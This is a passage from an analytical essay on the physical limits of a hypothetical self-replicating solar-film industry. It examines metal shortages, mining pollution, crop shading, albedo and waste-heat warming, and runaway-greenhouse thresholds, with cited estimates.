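The figures for caesium, iodine, tin, nickel and copper match the Geological Survey's 2026 summaries, but Binder leaves out two large sources that those summaries mention. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives an estimate of a further 3.5 billion tonnes of copper in undiscovered deposits. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes of nickel on the seabed.

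Binder writes that tin would become a constraint near 1 petawatt, and copper only once machines had covered most of the land. Judging by his own numbers, shortages would come earlier. The system would need more tin than the world's reserves at about half a petawatt. Demand for nickel, which he doesn't discuss, would exceed the resources in the table at 1.4 petawatts, and demand for copper would do so at 1.7. His tin figure also appears to include only two thin coatings of tin oxide. In today's all-perovskite tandem cells, the lower light-absorbing layer also contains tin, which could nearly double the amount needed.

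The figures in the column for 6 petawatts, however, are probably too high for a system that covers all land. They appear to be based on 40 watts from every square metre, before losses in batteries and power lines. After those losses the land would deliver about 4 petawatts, and the film, cables and batteries would need about a third less of each material. The copper needed would fall from 5,300 million tonnes to about 3,500 million. Known copper resources would still run out when the film covered about 43 percent of the land, but undiscovered deposits would be enough for the rest if they exist and machines can find them.

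### Which shortages have a way round?

Copper is the easiest to replace. Nearly all the copper in Binder's design is in cables and converter windings, and Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in power cable and electrical equipment. An aluminium wire weighs about half as much as a copper wire of the same resistance, but aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce. The switch would therefore use almost no extra energy, although the wires would be thicker.

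Companies have been slow to switch from copper to aluminium. Engineers long expected them to do so once copper cost three times as much. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the supply chains behind AI, reports that copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much for most of the past five years without causing a switch. Manufacturers tend to use less of an expensive metal before they abandon it. For a self-replicating system, having no copper at all would be a much stronger reason to switch than a high price.

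The nickel is almost entirely in the batteries. Machines could collect more from the seabed, or do without batteries and grow somewhat more slowly.

Iodine is plentiful in the oceans but very dilute. *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that they contain about 90 billion tonnes, at 0.06 parts per million. Each watt of Binder's system would need the iodine from about 1.5 tonnes of seawater. Lifting that much water ten metres takes about a sixth of the energy needed to build each watt of the system, and separating the iodine would take more. Some seaweeds accumulate iodine up to 0.45 percent of their dry weight, and the seaweed industry was a major source until 1959.

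Caesium is harder to find. Rubidium can replace it in many uses but is no easier to obtain (Tuck 2026, *Cesium*). According to *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources*, deposits of the main caesium mineral cluster around two grades, 2.4 percent and 0.035 percent caesium oxide, so the poorer group is about 70 times as dilute. At the lower grade, a 1-petawatt system would need more than 9 billion tonnes of ore, and nobody knows whether that much exists.

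Binder expects that engineers could design a film without caesium. Caesium mainly makes the perovskite crystals more stable, and a fast-growing system could tolerate film that fails after a few months. A caesium-free film is therefore a plausible solution, though nobody has tested one on this scale.

There is no demonstrated way to avoid using tin in this design. Friedline (2026), in *Tin*, describes the world's tin resources as extensive but gives no total, and the average crust contains only about 2 parts per million. Another metal oxide might work in the coatings, but the tin in the lower perovskite layer would be harder to replace because it helps that layer absorb infrared light.

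If machines could not obtain the perovskite film, they could use ordinary silicon panels instead. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the crust. But silicon panels take far longer to generate the energy used to make them, so the shortage would raise the minimum doubling time from weeks to roughly a year.

Recycling does little for a growing system, because scrap from a small system can't supply all the metal for a larger one, but it becomes essential when growth stops. Binder assumes that parts last a year, so a 1-petawatt system would scrap 884 million tonnes of copper annually. Even if it recovered 95 percent, it would lose 44 million tonnes a year, almost twice what the world's mines now produce. Today recycled copper meets about a third of world demand, and companies collect less than 5 percent of old rare-earth magnets, by Akimitsu's figures. Making cables and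 windings that last for decades would save more metal than improving recycling.

### Robots, chips and factories

Binder's table covers only the power system. The factories that build it would mostly use common materials. His aluminium smelting cell, for example, weighs about 200 tonnes and consists mainly of concrete, carbon, steel and firebrick. The windings, switches and core of the cell's power supply, including the copper, weigh about half a tonne.

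The rest of the economy would need much more copper. Mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year for an economy that uses 19 terawatts. If the economy doubled every year and used the same amount of copper per unit of output, six years of production would take about 1,450 million tonnes, nearly all known resources. The economy would then be 32 times its present size and use about 600 terawatts. An economy built like today's would therefore have to substitute other materials for most of its copper within five or six doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a figure of 20 billion tonnes of copper for 3.6 petawatts of solar power alone, about six times as much per watt as Binder's design.

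Computing still uses little copper. Data centres took about half a million tonnes in 2024, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which cites a projection of 3 million tonnes a year by 2050. Silicon would not run short, because the switches in Binder's converters would weigh about 2.7 million tonnes for an 18-terawatt system, and the world produces 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal a year.

Robot motors often contain rare-earth magnets. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) puts world production at 390,000 tonnes of oxide a year and reserves at more than 85 million tonnes. In May 2026 the US Geological Survey almost halved its reserves estimate for Brazil, which lowered the world estimate to more than 75 million tonnes (USGS, *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026). If each robot needed one kilogram of oxide, an illustrative figure, a year's production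 would be enough for 390 million robots and the reserves for 75 billion.

That would be plenty for a very large industry, but not for 100 trillion robots, the most that Davidson and Hadshar say the Earth could power. Each robot's share of the reserves would be less than a gram of rare earths. Its share of known resources of other metals would be 15 grams of copper and 2.6 kilograms of iron. Building that many human-sized robots would require mining ordinary rock or using other materials.

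Rare earths are easier to avoid. Ferrite magnets contain none, but Akimitsu puts them at about a tenth the strength of neodymium magnets. Motors can also work without permanent magnets.

In the early stages, political decisions could cause shortages before deposits ran out. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and produces 99 percent of its primary gallium, which some chips contain. It banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production, and the ore already being processed could supply five times the present output if refineries installed the equipment to recover it. Other countries could get round such a ban, but building the plants would take years.

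### Would rising prices end the growth?

Critics of the industrial explosion object that robot factories would still need raw materials to make steel and copper. They argue that once the factories buy on a large scale, energy and material prices will rise so much that growth will no longer be profitable.

Recent experience with copper gives this objection some support. According to Akimitsu, the average price rose from about $6,200 a tonne in 2020 to $13,100 in the first half of 2026. Higher prices turn more deposits into reserves, but a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) models the supply of electrical equipment and finds that making this equipment would use all the copper available for it from 2027 onwards.

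The shortage would be far worse if solar power doubled every 16 days. Growing from 18 to 36 terawatts in that time would take a million tonnes of copper a day, about 16 times what mines produce now. Robots might build mines faster than people do, but they would still have to find the ore, drill to measure it and remove the rock above it.

Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. If materials became ten times as expensive to extract, total costs would rise by only about 9 percent. He acknowledges that his growth estimates leave out depletion, which makes extraction more expensive over time.

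A high price also slows growth less than the objection assumes. When copper is scarce, much of the extra money goes to mine owners, who can invest it in more machines. The whole economy slows because each tonne requires more energy and equipment.

By that measure, mining matters more than its 1 percent share suggests. Doubling the equipment needed for mining added a month to Binder's 11-month doubling time. If the effect grew in proportion, a tenfold increase in equipment would raise the doubling time to about 20 months, and a hundredfold increase to about nine years. These figures are rough because Binder's results are in whole months, but they show that his reply is convincing for moderate increases and much weaker for extreme ones.

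Past prices of raw materials partly support Binder's side. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive. According to *Photons = Tokens*, prices stayed level or fell because discovery, recycling and substitution outpaced demand. But demand then grew slowly enough for companies to adapt. To grow from 1 to 2 petawatts, Binder's system would need more copper than all the world's mines have produced since 1970.

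Known deposits are large enough for the first few doublings, so the main problem during that period would be the time it takes to open mines. After that, any design that depended on a scarce element would face steeply rising costs. The costs of iron, aluminium and silicon should rise much less because these elements are so common. The inch of desert soil that auxons were meant to scrape up contains about three times as much iron as Binder's system needs for the same area. Rising costs would end the growth only if the machines needed a scarce element that they could not replace.

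### What would the mining do to land and water?

At today's ore grades, miners would have to process about 180 billion tonnes of rock to get the copper for a 1-petawatt system, nearly 40 times what they now process in a year. Piled 50 metres high, the waste would cover roughly 2,200 square kilometres, a tiny area compared with the system's 38 million square kilometres of film. But the effects of the waste would spread well beyond the pits. If the machines had to get their copper from ordinary rock, making enough film to cover all land would require digging up the equivalent of a layer 14 centimetres deep across every continent.

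Most copper ore contains sulphur. Chalcopyrite, the main copper mineral, contains about a tonne of sulphur for each tonne of copper. Smelting enough chalcopyrite to supply the copper for a 1-petawatt system would release about 1.8 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain. Smelters could capture the gas and turn it into about 2.7 billion tonnes of sulphuric acid, but the machines would have to use, store or neutralise the acid.

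Waste rock can pollute water for decades after a mine closes. When rain and air reach the sulphides left in the rock, they form acid, which dissolves toxic metals and carries them into rivers and groundwater. Copper mills grind ore to a fine powder, mix it with water, and usually store the wet waste behind dams. If a dam fails, the waste can bury farmland and villages downstream.

Taking scarce elements from the sea would extend the damage to marine life. To supply a system that covered all land, iodine plants would have to process about 0.4 percent of the ocean's water, killing many of the small organisms they drew in. Machines that gathered nickel from the seabed would strip away the surface that many animals there live on.

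People already resist mining on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the Philippine province of Palawan announced a 50-year ban on new mining permits, Stewart reports, and opposition from local communities can delay a mine for years. Mining to supply the machines could ruin the water and farmland of whole regions, although it is unlikely by itself to make the Earth uninhabitable. The damage would depend partly on whether the machines' owners paid to contain the waste, even though containing it would not speed up growth.

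## What would happen if solar panels covered most of the land?

Most crops would fail because the panels would block the light they need, and people would starve because the world's grain stores hold only a few months' supply. The panels would also darken pale ground, and would probably warm the planet by several degrees and shift rainfall between continents. Panels on only about 0.3 percent of the land would supply all the energy people use now.

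### How long would it take?

If Binder's plastic solar film covered all the land, at an average of 40 watts per square metre, it would generate

149 × 10¹² m² × 40 W/m² ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ W, or 6 petawatts

This is more than 300 times the 19 terawatts people now use, or a little over eight doublings. That growth would take about eight years at one doubling a year, or a little over four months at one every 16 days. The total is somewhat high because it treats Antarctica as sunny and ignores losses in batteries and power lines, but those losses amount to only about half a doubling.

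An expanding system might have to start with much less than the whole world's energy supply. At the end of 2025, the world's solar panels had a capacity of 2.96 terawatts, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026). Capacity means output in full sun, and real output is far lower because of night, clouds and low sun. Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of 0.32 terawatts, according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). The count below assumes that all of this power goes into making film.

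| Start | Target | Doublings | At one a year | At one every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present energy use, 19 terawatts | All land, 6 petawatts | 8.3 | 8 years | 4.4 months |
| Present solar output, 0.32 terawatts | All land, 6 petawatts | 14.2 | 14 years | 7.5 months |
| Present solar output, 0.32 terawatts | All land and sea, 20 petawatts | 16 | 16 years | 8.4 months |

Solar power is growing much more slowly than this. SolarPower Europe reports that capacity tripled in four years, which means it doubled about every two and a half. At that pace, 14 doublings would take 36 years. Growth is now slowing, and SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8 percent in 2026, the first drop in over 20 years. The International Energy Agency forecasts 3.6 terawatts of additions between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which would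 roughly double today's capacity in about five years.

If the world kept adding 690 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, as it did in 2025, covering the land would take more than 50,000 years. The short times in the table are possible only with machines that build more machines. Congested grids and a lack of buyers at midday are the main limits on solar power today, but neither would restrain a system that used its own power to grow.

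The seas have 2.4 times the area of the land, but the machines would need fewer than two more doublings to cover them with floating panels, or only four weeks at 16 days per doubling. Building at sea would be harder, since waves would tear thin film and salt water corrodes metal. The panels would also shade the plankton that nearly all marine life feeds on, so fishing could not replace lost harvests.

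### What happens under the panels?

Panels on frames make the ground beneath them darker, cooler and often damper. *A mosaic of microclimates* (Armstrong, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of large solar fields. All 11 studies that measured the light available to plants found less under the panels, in some cases by almost 90 percent. Soil was cooler in 13 of 14 studies, and at one site in Arizona it was up to 9.8 °C cooler than bare ground nearby.

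Rain runs off the lower edge of each panel and soaks into a narrow strip of ground. Shade slows evaporation, so 10 of 15 studies found moister soil under the panels, including all four in deserts. Five of 14 studies found warmer air, two found cooler air, and most of the others found no clear difference.

The gaps between rows in these fields average five metres, so some light and rain still reach the soil. Binder's film would cover the ground in a continuous sheet. Seedlings under it would die for lack of light, and soil animals and microbes would run out of fresh plant matter to eat. A shower of 10 millimetres would send 10,000 tonnes of water off each square kilometre, so the machines would need large drains to keep their equipment from flooding.

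More than half of the rain that falls on land returns to the air from plants and soil, and some of it falls again farther inland. If panels sealed the ground across a continent, most of this recycled rain would be lost. Any farms left in the interior could then suffer drought, even with no panels nearby.

#### How much shade can crops tolerate?

Dupraz (2023), in *Assessment of the ground coverage ratio of agrivoltaic systems as a proxy*, collected 129 yield measurements for 27 crops in nine countries, from fields and greenhouses that combine crops with solar panels (agrivoltaics). Where the panel area was a quarter of the field's area, crops yielded about 80 percent as much as in full sun. Where it was half, as is typical of an ordinary solar plant, they yielded about 60 percent as much. Posts and access roads take up roughly another tenth of the land.

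Staple foods suffer most. Dupraz compares the results with a separate synthesis of shading experiments, most of which used nets instead of panels:

| Crop | Change in yield at 25 percent shade | Change in yield at 50 percent shade |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | −40% | −60% |
| Beans, peas and other grain legumes | −30% | −60% |
| Root crops | −25% | −50% |
| Wheat, rice and similar cereals | −20% | −45% |
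| Leafy vegetables | 0 | −25% |
| Grass and other forage | 0 | −20% |
| Berries | +15% | 0 |

Shade can help crops in hot, dry places. Dupraz mentions a trial in Arizona in which tomatoes yielded nearly twice as much near panels, but leaves it out of the analysis because the panels stood alone and the share of ground they covered was unclear. Nearly all the other measurements come from temperate crops. A harvest would obviously fail under a continuous opaque sheet, but none of these measurements comes from a field with panels over much more than half the ground, so we can't tell from them how much cover it would take.

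### Why food would run out long before oxygen

If solar panels replaced the plants that make oxygen, people would still have a large supply to breathe. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and all the people in the world use up only about 2.5 billion tonnes a year by breathing. At that rate, the supply would last for nearly 500,000 years.

Decay would use more oxygen, though still very little. Land plants and soils contain at most about 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. If all of it rotted or burned, it would consume 8 trillion tonnes of oxygen, less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen content of the air would fall from 20.9 to about 20.8 percent, which would reduce the oxygen in each breath by less than climbing a low hill does.

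The carbon dioxide from cleared forests would matter far more. Living plants on land hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, as much as fossil fuels release in more than 40 years at the present rate. If machines cleared the forests and left the wood to rot, they would add greatly to global warming.

Food has no comparable reserve. The world's grain stores hold roughly a third of a year's consumption, and most vegetables, fruit and milk would spoil long before the grain ran out. Cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, or 11 percent of the land. If the machines spread evenly over all land and doubled every 16 days, they would cover the last half of the cropland in 16 days, which is less time than any major crop needs to ripen. People would then have a few months of stored food, plus livestock they could no longer feed.

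### How much land do people need?

There are about 8.3 billion people, so each person's share of present cropland is a little under 2,000 square metres. Pasture covers 32 million square kilometres, twice as much as cropland, and the two together occupy about a third of the land.

People could live on less land. An adult who ate only grain would need about 260 kilograms a year. At the world's average cereal yield of about 4 tonnes per hectare, growing that much takes 650 square metres, or a little over 5 million square kilometres for everyone. That is less than 4 percent of the world's land, but it doesn't account for waste, bad harvests, a healthy diet or seed for the next year. The farmland would also still need enough rain and a tolerable climate.

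Indoor farms with electric lights could replace some of the farmland. People consume food energy at a rate of about 1 terawatt. If the farms turned 1 percent of their electricity into food energy, an illustrative figure, feeding everyone would take about 100 terawatts. This is five times the power people now use for all purposes, but less than 2 percent of the output of fully covered land. The farms would have to be running before the fields disappeared, and someone would have to supply them with power.

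#### Would power companies outbid farmers?

A hectare of Binder's film would generate about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for $35,000, while a hectare of grain brings in about $1,000 at $250 a tonne. But the film would earn about as much in a desert. As long as bare land is plentiful, a power company has no reason to pay more for a field than it saves by building there instead of in a desert.

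The savings could still be large enough to displace farmers. Sending the power 1,000 kilometres adds about six days to the payback time of Binder's system. One hectare produces almost $600 worth of electricity in six days, and the company would save that much every year because the equipment lasts only a year. Cropland in the United States rents for about $400 a hectare. Farmers near factories would therefore have to raise their grain price by up to $150 a tonne to keep their land, even while most deserts were empty. Farmland also tends to be flat and already cleared, so it is faster to cover than forest or mountains.

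Food prices would rise much further once the bare land ran out. A farmer would then have to earn nearly as much per hectare as the film does, which would mean charging almost $9,000 a tonne for grain. A year's supply for one person would cost about $2,300, more than billions of people now have to live on. People who owned shares in the machines could still afford to eat, but those who had lost their jobs to the machines and owned nothing could starve while farms still produced food for others.

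Energy production already displaces food on a small scale in the United States, where roughly a third of the maize crop goes to make fuel. Laws can protect harvests from solar panels, and some already do. According to Dupraz, France allows panels over cropland only if yields don't fall, while Japan requires at least 80 percent of the normal yield and Germany 66 percent. These rules work because officials can inspect a field and cut off its subsidies. They would be harder to enforce against machines that covered a country with panels in weeks.

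### How dark panels change the heat balance

*Albedo* is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. Measurements at a dryland site in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* give an albedo of 0.38 for the desert and 0.17 for a solar field. The field therefore absorbs an extra 21 percent of the sunlight. Some of the absorbed energy leaves as electricity, so the change in heat at the site is

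sunlight × (fall in albedo − share exported as electricity)

If the desert receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and the panels export 15 percent of it, the desert gains 12 watts per square metre. If they export 20 percent, as Binder's film would, it gains 2. Where the ground is as dark as the panels, as in many forests, the same film would remove 40 watts per square metre.

The exported electricity turns into heat wherever people or machines use it, so cities and factories warm up instead. The extra heat for the planet as a whole therefore depends only on how much the panels lower its albedo. Fission and fusion power are different because they add heat that did not come from the Sun.

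A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface and eventually warms it by about 3 °C. Applied to the 27 petawatts of sunlight that reach the land, the same relationship gives a rough idea of the warming from panels on all of it:

| Average fall in albedo | Extra heat absorbed | Average over the whole Earth | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.4 petawatts | 0.8 watts per square metre | 0.6 °C |
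| 0.10 | 2.7 petawatts | 5 watts per square metre | 4 °C |
| 0.21 | 5.7 petawatts | 11 watts per square metre | 8 °C |

The smallest fall in reflectivity is the average that satellites recorded at 116 solar sites, as Armstrong and colleagues report. It is probably too low for continuous film, because ordinary solar fields have gaps between their rows. The largest is the fall if all land were pale desert, so it is certainly too high. The middle figure is only an illustration, but snow and pale deserts cover enough of the land to make it plausible. None of the figures includes the effects of carbon released by dead plants or the loss of cooling by evaporation.

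Panels floating on the sea could offset part of the warming, because open water reflects about 6 percent of sunlight, less than most panels do.

### What climate models show

Climate models can also simulate how heat moves and where rain falls. *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (Hu and colleagues, 2016) modeled panels in deserts and cities, in a world that had already cut its carbon emissions sharply. The panels alone cooled the regions around them because they converted so much sunlight into electricity. When the model also included the heat released by using that electricity, mostly in cities, the warming offset the cooling.

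The deserts cooled by nearly 2 °C and urban areas warmed by more than 1 °C, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). The average global temperature change was small compared with the warming expected from fossil fuels, but winds and rainfall shifted. The team ran several versions, including one with fewer panels that Hu called "more realistic" in The Cullman Times' *Surprising study finds that solar energy can also cause climate change* (2015). Every version produced enough electricity to meet world demand in 2100.

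#### Panels across the Sahara

In later simulations, the Sahara warmed instead of cooling. Based on the heat formula, the likely reason is that whether a desert warms or cools depends on small differences in how dark and efficient the panels are.

Li and colleagues (2018) found that solar farms on a fifth of the Sahara would bring more rain. Lu and Smith explain in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* that the panels heat the desert more than the surrounding sea, so warm air rises and moist air flows in from the ocean. Plants grow in the wetter soil. They are darker than sand, so they absorb more sunlight and strengthen the effect. A similar process probably helped to keep the Sahara green until about 5,000 years ago.

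In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate and vegetation cover*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) modeled how such farms would affect the rest of the world. Their model linked the atmosphere to the oceans, sea ice and vegetation, so a change in the Sahara could affect all of them. They compared the present climate with two cases, in which panels covered 20 percent and 50 percent of the Sahara. Most of the following results come from conference slides on the same work, *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

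| Result | 20 percent of the Sahara | 50 percent of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, before plants shade any panels | 91 terawatts | 218 terawatts |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara | 0.1 millimetres a day | 0.4 millimetres a day |
| Average global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7 percent | 5.3 percent |

The tropical rain belt moved north. The Amazon lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained, and parts of the rainforest died back. Tropical cyclones became more frequent off North America and East Asia. Extra cloud also reduced the output of solar panels in southern Europe, India and several other regions, so one very large solar farm could make others less productive.

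The global warming in this model agrees well with the albedo calculation. If the Sahara's area is 9 million square kilometres, its average sunlight is 250 watts per square metre and its albedo falls by 0.21, the same method gives warming of 0.14 °C and 0.35 °C. This makes the estimates for all land somewhat more credible, although the larger Sahara case covers only about 3 percent of the world's land. Winds and rain could respond quite differently if whole continents changed at once.

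The model also leaves out dust. Wind carries Saharan dust across the Atlantic, where it supplies nutrients to the ocean and the Amazon. Lu and Smith expect that a greener desert would release less dust, which could make the distant effects larger than the model predicts.

### How different is partial cover?

A moderate amount of solar power can cool the planet if it replaces fossil fuels. Yirka's *Global rooftop solar panels could cool Earth by 0.13°C, modeling study suggests* describes a simulation in which panels on every roof in the world replace other power sources, and global temperatures fall by up to 0.13 °C. Rooftop panels also take up no farmland, so they don't reduce food production.

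Farms can share their land with panels too. pv magazine's *The impact of agrivoltaics on potato farming* (2026) reports simulations in which a shared field has a land equivalent ratio of 1.58, meaning that growing the same potatoes and generating the same power on separate plots would take 58 percent more land. The potato harvest was still smaller than in an open field. Denser panels reduce harvests more. In *Agrivoltaics for Rural Development*, a study of Mexican maize farms, panels that block 65.5 percent of the light over the growing season reduce expected yields by 44.8 percent for tomatoes and 26.5 percent for lettuce.

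If panels like Binder's were spread evenly over every field and shaded a quarter of all cropland, they would generate about 160 terawatts, eight times present human energy use. By Dupraz's average, the world would lose about a fifth of its harvest, and a larger share of its maize and beans. Farmers could probably make up for this by feeding less grain to animals. The danger is that a system that doubles regularly would quickly grow past this stage.

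| Extent of the panels | Share of all land | Power | Time until all land is covered, doubling yearly | Time until all land is covered, doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for present energy use | 0.3% | 19 terawatts | 8.3 years | 133 days |
| A fifth of the Sahara | 1.2% | 91 terawatts | 6 years | 97 days |
| A quarter of all cropland | 2.7% | 160 terawatts | 5.2 years | 84 days |
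| Half of the Sahara | 3% | 218 terawatts | 4.8 years | 76 days |
| All land except crops and pasture | 68% | 4,000 terawatts | 7 months | 9 days |

Even if the machines left farmland until last, they would reach it in the middle of their final doubling, after the climate had already changed. If they doubled every year, they would then cover all the farmland in about seven months, long enough for people to harvest one more crop in many places. If they doubled every 16 days, they would cover it in nine days.

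## How much power could be used on Earth before it became too hot?

Every 700 terawatts of new heat, about 36 times the power people now use, would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 1 °C. Adding 6,000 terawatts of fusion power, or of solar power beamed down from space, would warm it by about 9 °C. That could make much of the planet too hot for people, but it would not boil the oceans.

### Where used energy ends up

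Nearly all the energy that people and machines use turns into heat. A car's brakes turn its motion into heat, and the light from a lamp warms whatever absorbs it. Because space is a vacuum, the Earth can get rid of this *waste heat* only by radiating it as infrared light. Warmer objects radiate more, so the planet warms until it gives off as much energy as it takes in.

Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have heated the Earth anyway, but they add heat where they darken the surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that perfectly black and efficient panels would add heat equal to 30 percent of the power they supplied. Real panels can add a larger share because they must absorb several watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity.

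Fossil fuels and nuclear power release energy that was stored in the ground or in water, so all their heat is new. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down also adds new heat, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth. The carbon dioxide from fossil fuels causes far more warming than the heat from burning them, and it overtakes that heat within months, according to Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months*.

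Fossil fuels also couldn't supply petawatts for long. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the world's coal, oil and gas resources contain about 640,000 exajoules. At 6 petawatts, machines would use them up in a little over three years. Known uranium would last 11 days in today's reactors, or about three years in reactors that got a hundred times as much energy from it. Only fusion or beamed power could keep adding heat at that rate.

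### From watts to degrees

Present energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts waste heat at one thirty-sixth of the heat the planet is now accumulating.

Waste heat is already significant in some regions. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* reports that it averages 0.39 watts per square metre across the continental United States and 0.68 across western Europe, which is up to 40 percent of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

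If nothing else changed, the Earth would radiate an extra 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, according to the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. But warming also causes further warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. The rule used earlier for solar panels, 3 °C for every 4 watts per square metre, includes these feedbacks. The table assumes the rule also holds for waste heat.

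| New heat | Multiple of present energy use | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 terawatts | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 terawatts | 5 | 0.2 | 0.06 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1 petawatt | 53 | 2 | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 6 petawatts | 316 | 12 | 3.7 °C | 9 °C |

Binder's solar film would generate six petawatts if it covered all the world's land. As new heat, that much power would have about three times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, or roughly 9 °C of warming. Climate scientists consider anything from 2.5 to 4 °C likely for a doubling, so the warming could be 7 to 12 °C. Feedbacks may also grow stronger in a much hotter climate.

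Balbi and Lingam use a formula without feedbacks:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the sunlight arriving at the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre. For 12 watts of waste heat per square metre, the formula gives 3.5 °C of warming. In a test using the waste heat forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the formula's estimate is somewhat too low.

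By some estimates, a rapid rise of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because each extinction endangers the species that depended on the one lost. With feedbacks, about 4 petawatts of new heat would cause that much warming. A rise of 12 °C, which would take about 8 petawatts, could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and, in hot weather, loses most of it by sweating. If the air is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating and even a healthy person in the shade dies within hours.

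A society with this much power could shade the planet. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) describes a proposed swarm of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun that would block 1.8 percent of sunlight. The swarm would have to block about 5 percent to cancel 12 watts per square metre. Crops could tolerate the loss, but someone would have to keep replacing the shades, which might last only decades.

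### The threshold for a runaway greenhouse

The Earth normally restores its heat balance by warming up and radiating more. This stops working in a very hot, wet atmosphere, because water vapour absorbs almost all the infrared light from the ground. Only the upper air can then radiate to space, and its temperature hardly changes as the surface warms. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that such a planet can radiate at most around 300 watts per square metre. If it takes in more, it enters a *runaway greenhouse* and keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100 °C. At that temperature the ground glows at shorter wavelengths, some of which pass through the steam and escape to space.

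Carbon dioxide is very unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse, because it warms the surface without increasing the energy that the planet has to radiate. Waste heat adds to that energy. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026), which studies planets heated from inside by tides, likewise adds internal heat to sunlight when testing whether a planet has crossed the runaway threshold.

The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, which leaves a margin of 60 watts per square metre, or 31 petawatts in total. The real margin is probably smaller, because a warmer Earth has less ice and more water vapour and so absorbs more sunlight. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) included these effects in a three-dimensional climate model. In the simulations, the runaway began when average sunlight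 rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. At the Earth's present reflectivity, that increase is equivalent to adding about 24 watts of heat per square metre, or 12 petawatts in total.

Other estimates vary widely. Kane and Miles adopt a threshold of 6 percent more sunlight than now, which corresponds to about 7 petawatts of new heat. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) also quotes an early estimate of 41 percent, or about 50 petawatts. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) found the same threshold as Leconte and colleagues, 375 watts, for a planet with the Earth's continents and carbon dioxide. However, it used a later version of the same model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

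Chaverot and colleagues also tested whether a runaway greenhouse effect can be reversed. On a simulated ocean planet without carbon dioxide, 400 watts of sunlight per square meter started a runaway. It continued when they cut the sunlight to 375 watts, but stopped at 350. Machines that had set off a runaway might therefore have to reduce their power use well below the level that started it.

### How soon could growth reach these limits?

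The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson published an early and widely cited estimate in 2008. As Balbi and Lingam summarise it, Earth would warm by about 10 °C in 350 years if energy use kept growing at roughly its present pace.

The arithmetic is correct. At 2 percent a year, energy use would grow about 1,000-fold in 350 years, and waste heat would reach 38 watts per square metre. By the formula above, that would warm the Earth by 11 °C. With feedbacks, warming would reach 10 °C about 50 years sooner. If energy use doubled every year, it would take only eight and a half years to reach the level that causes this 10 °C of warming, although the warming would come later. These estimates assume that all the power adds new heat, so they would not apply to an economy that ran on solar panels.

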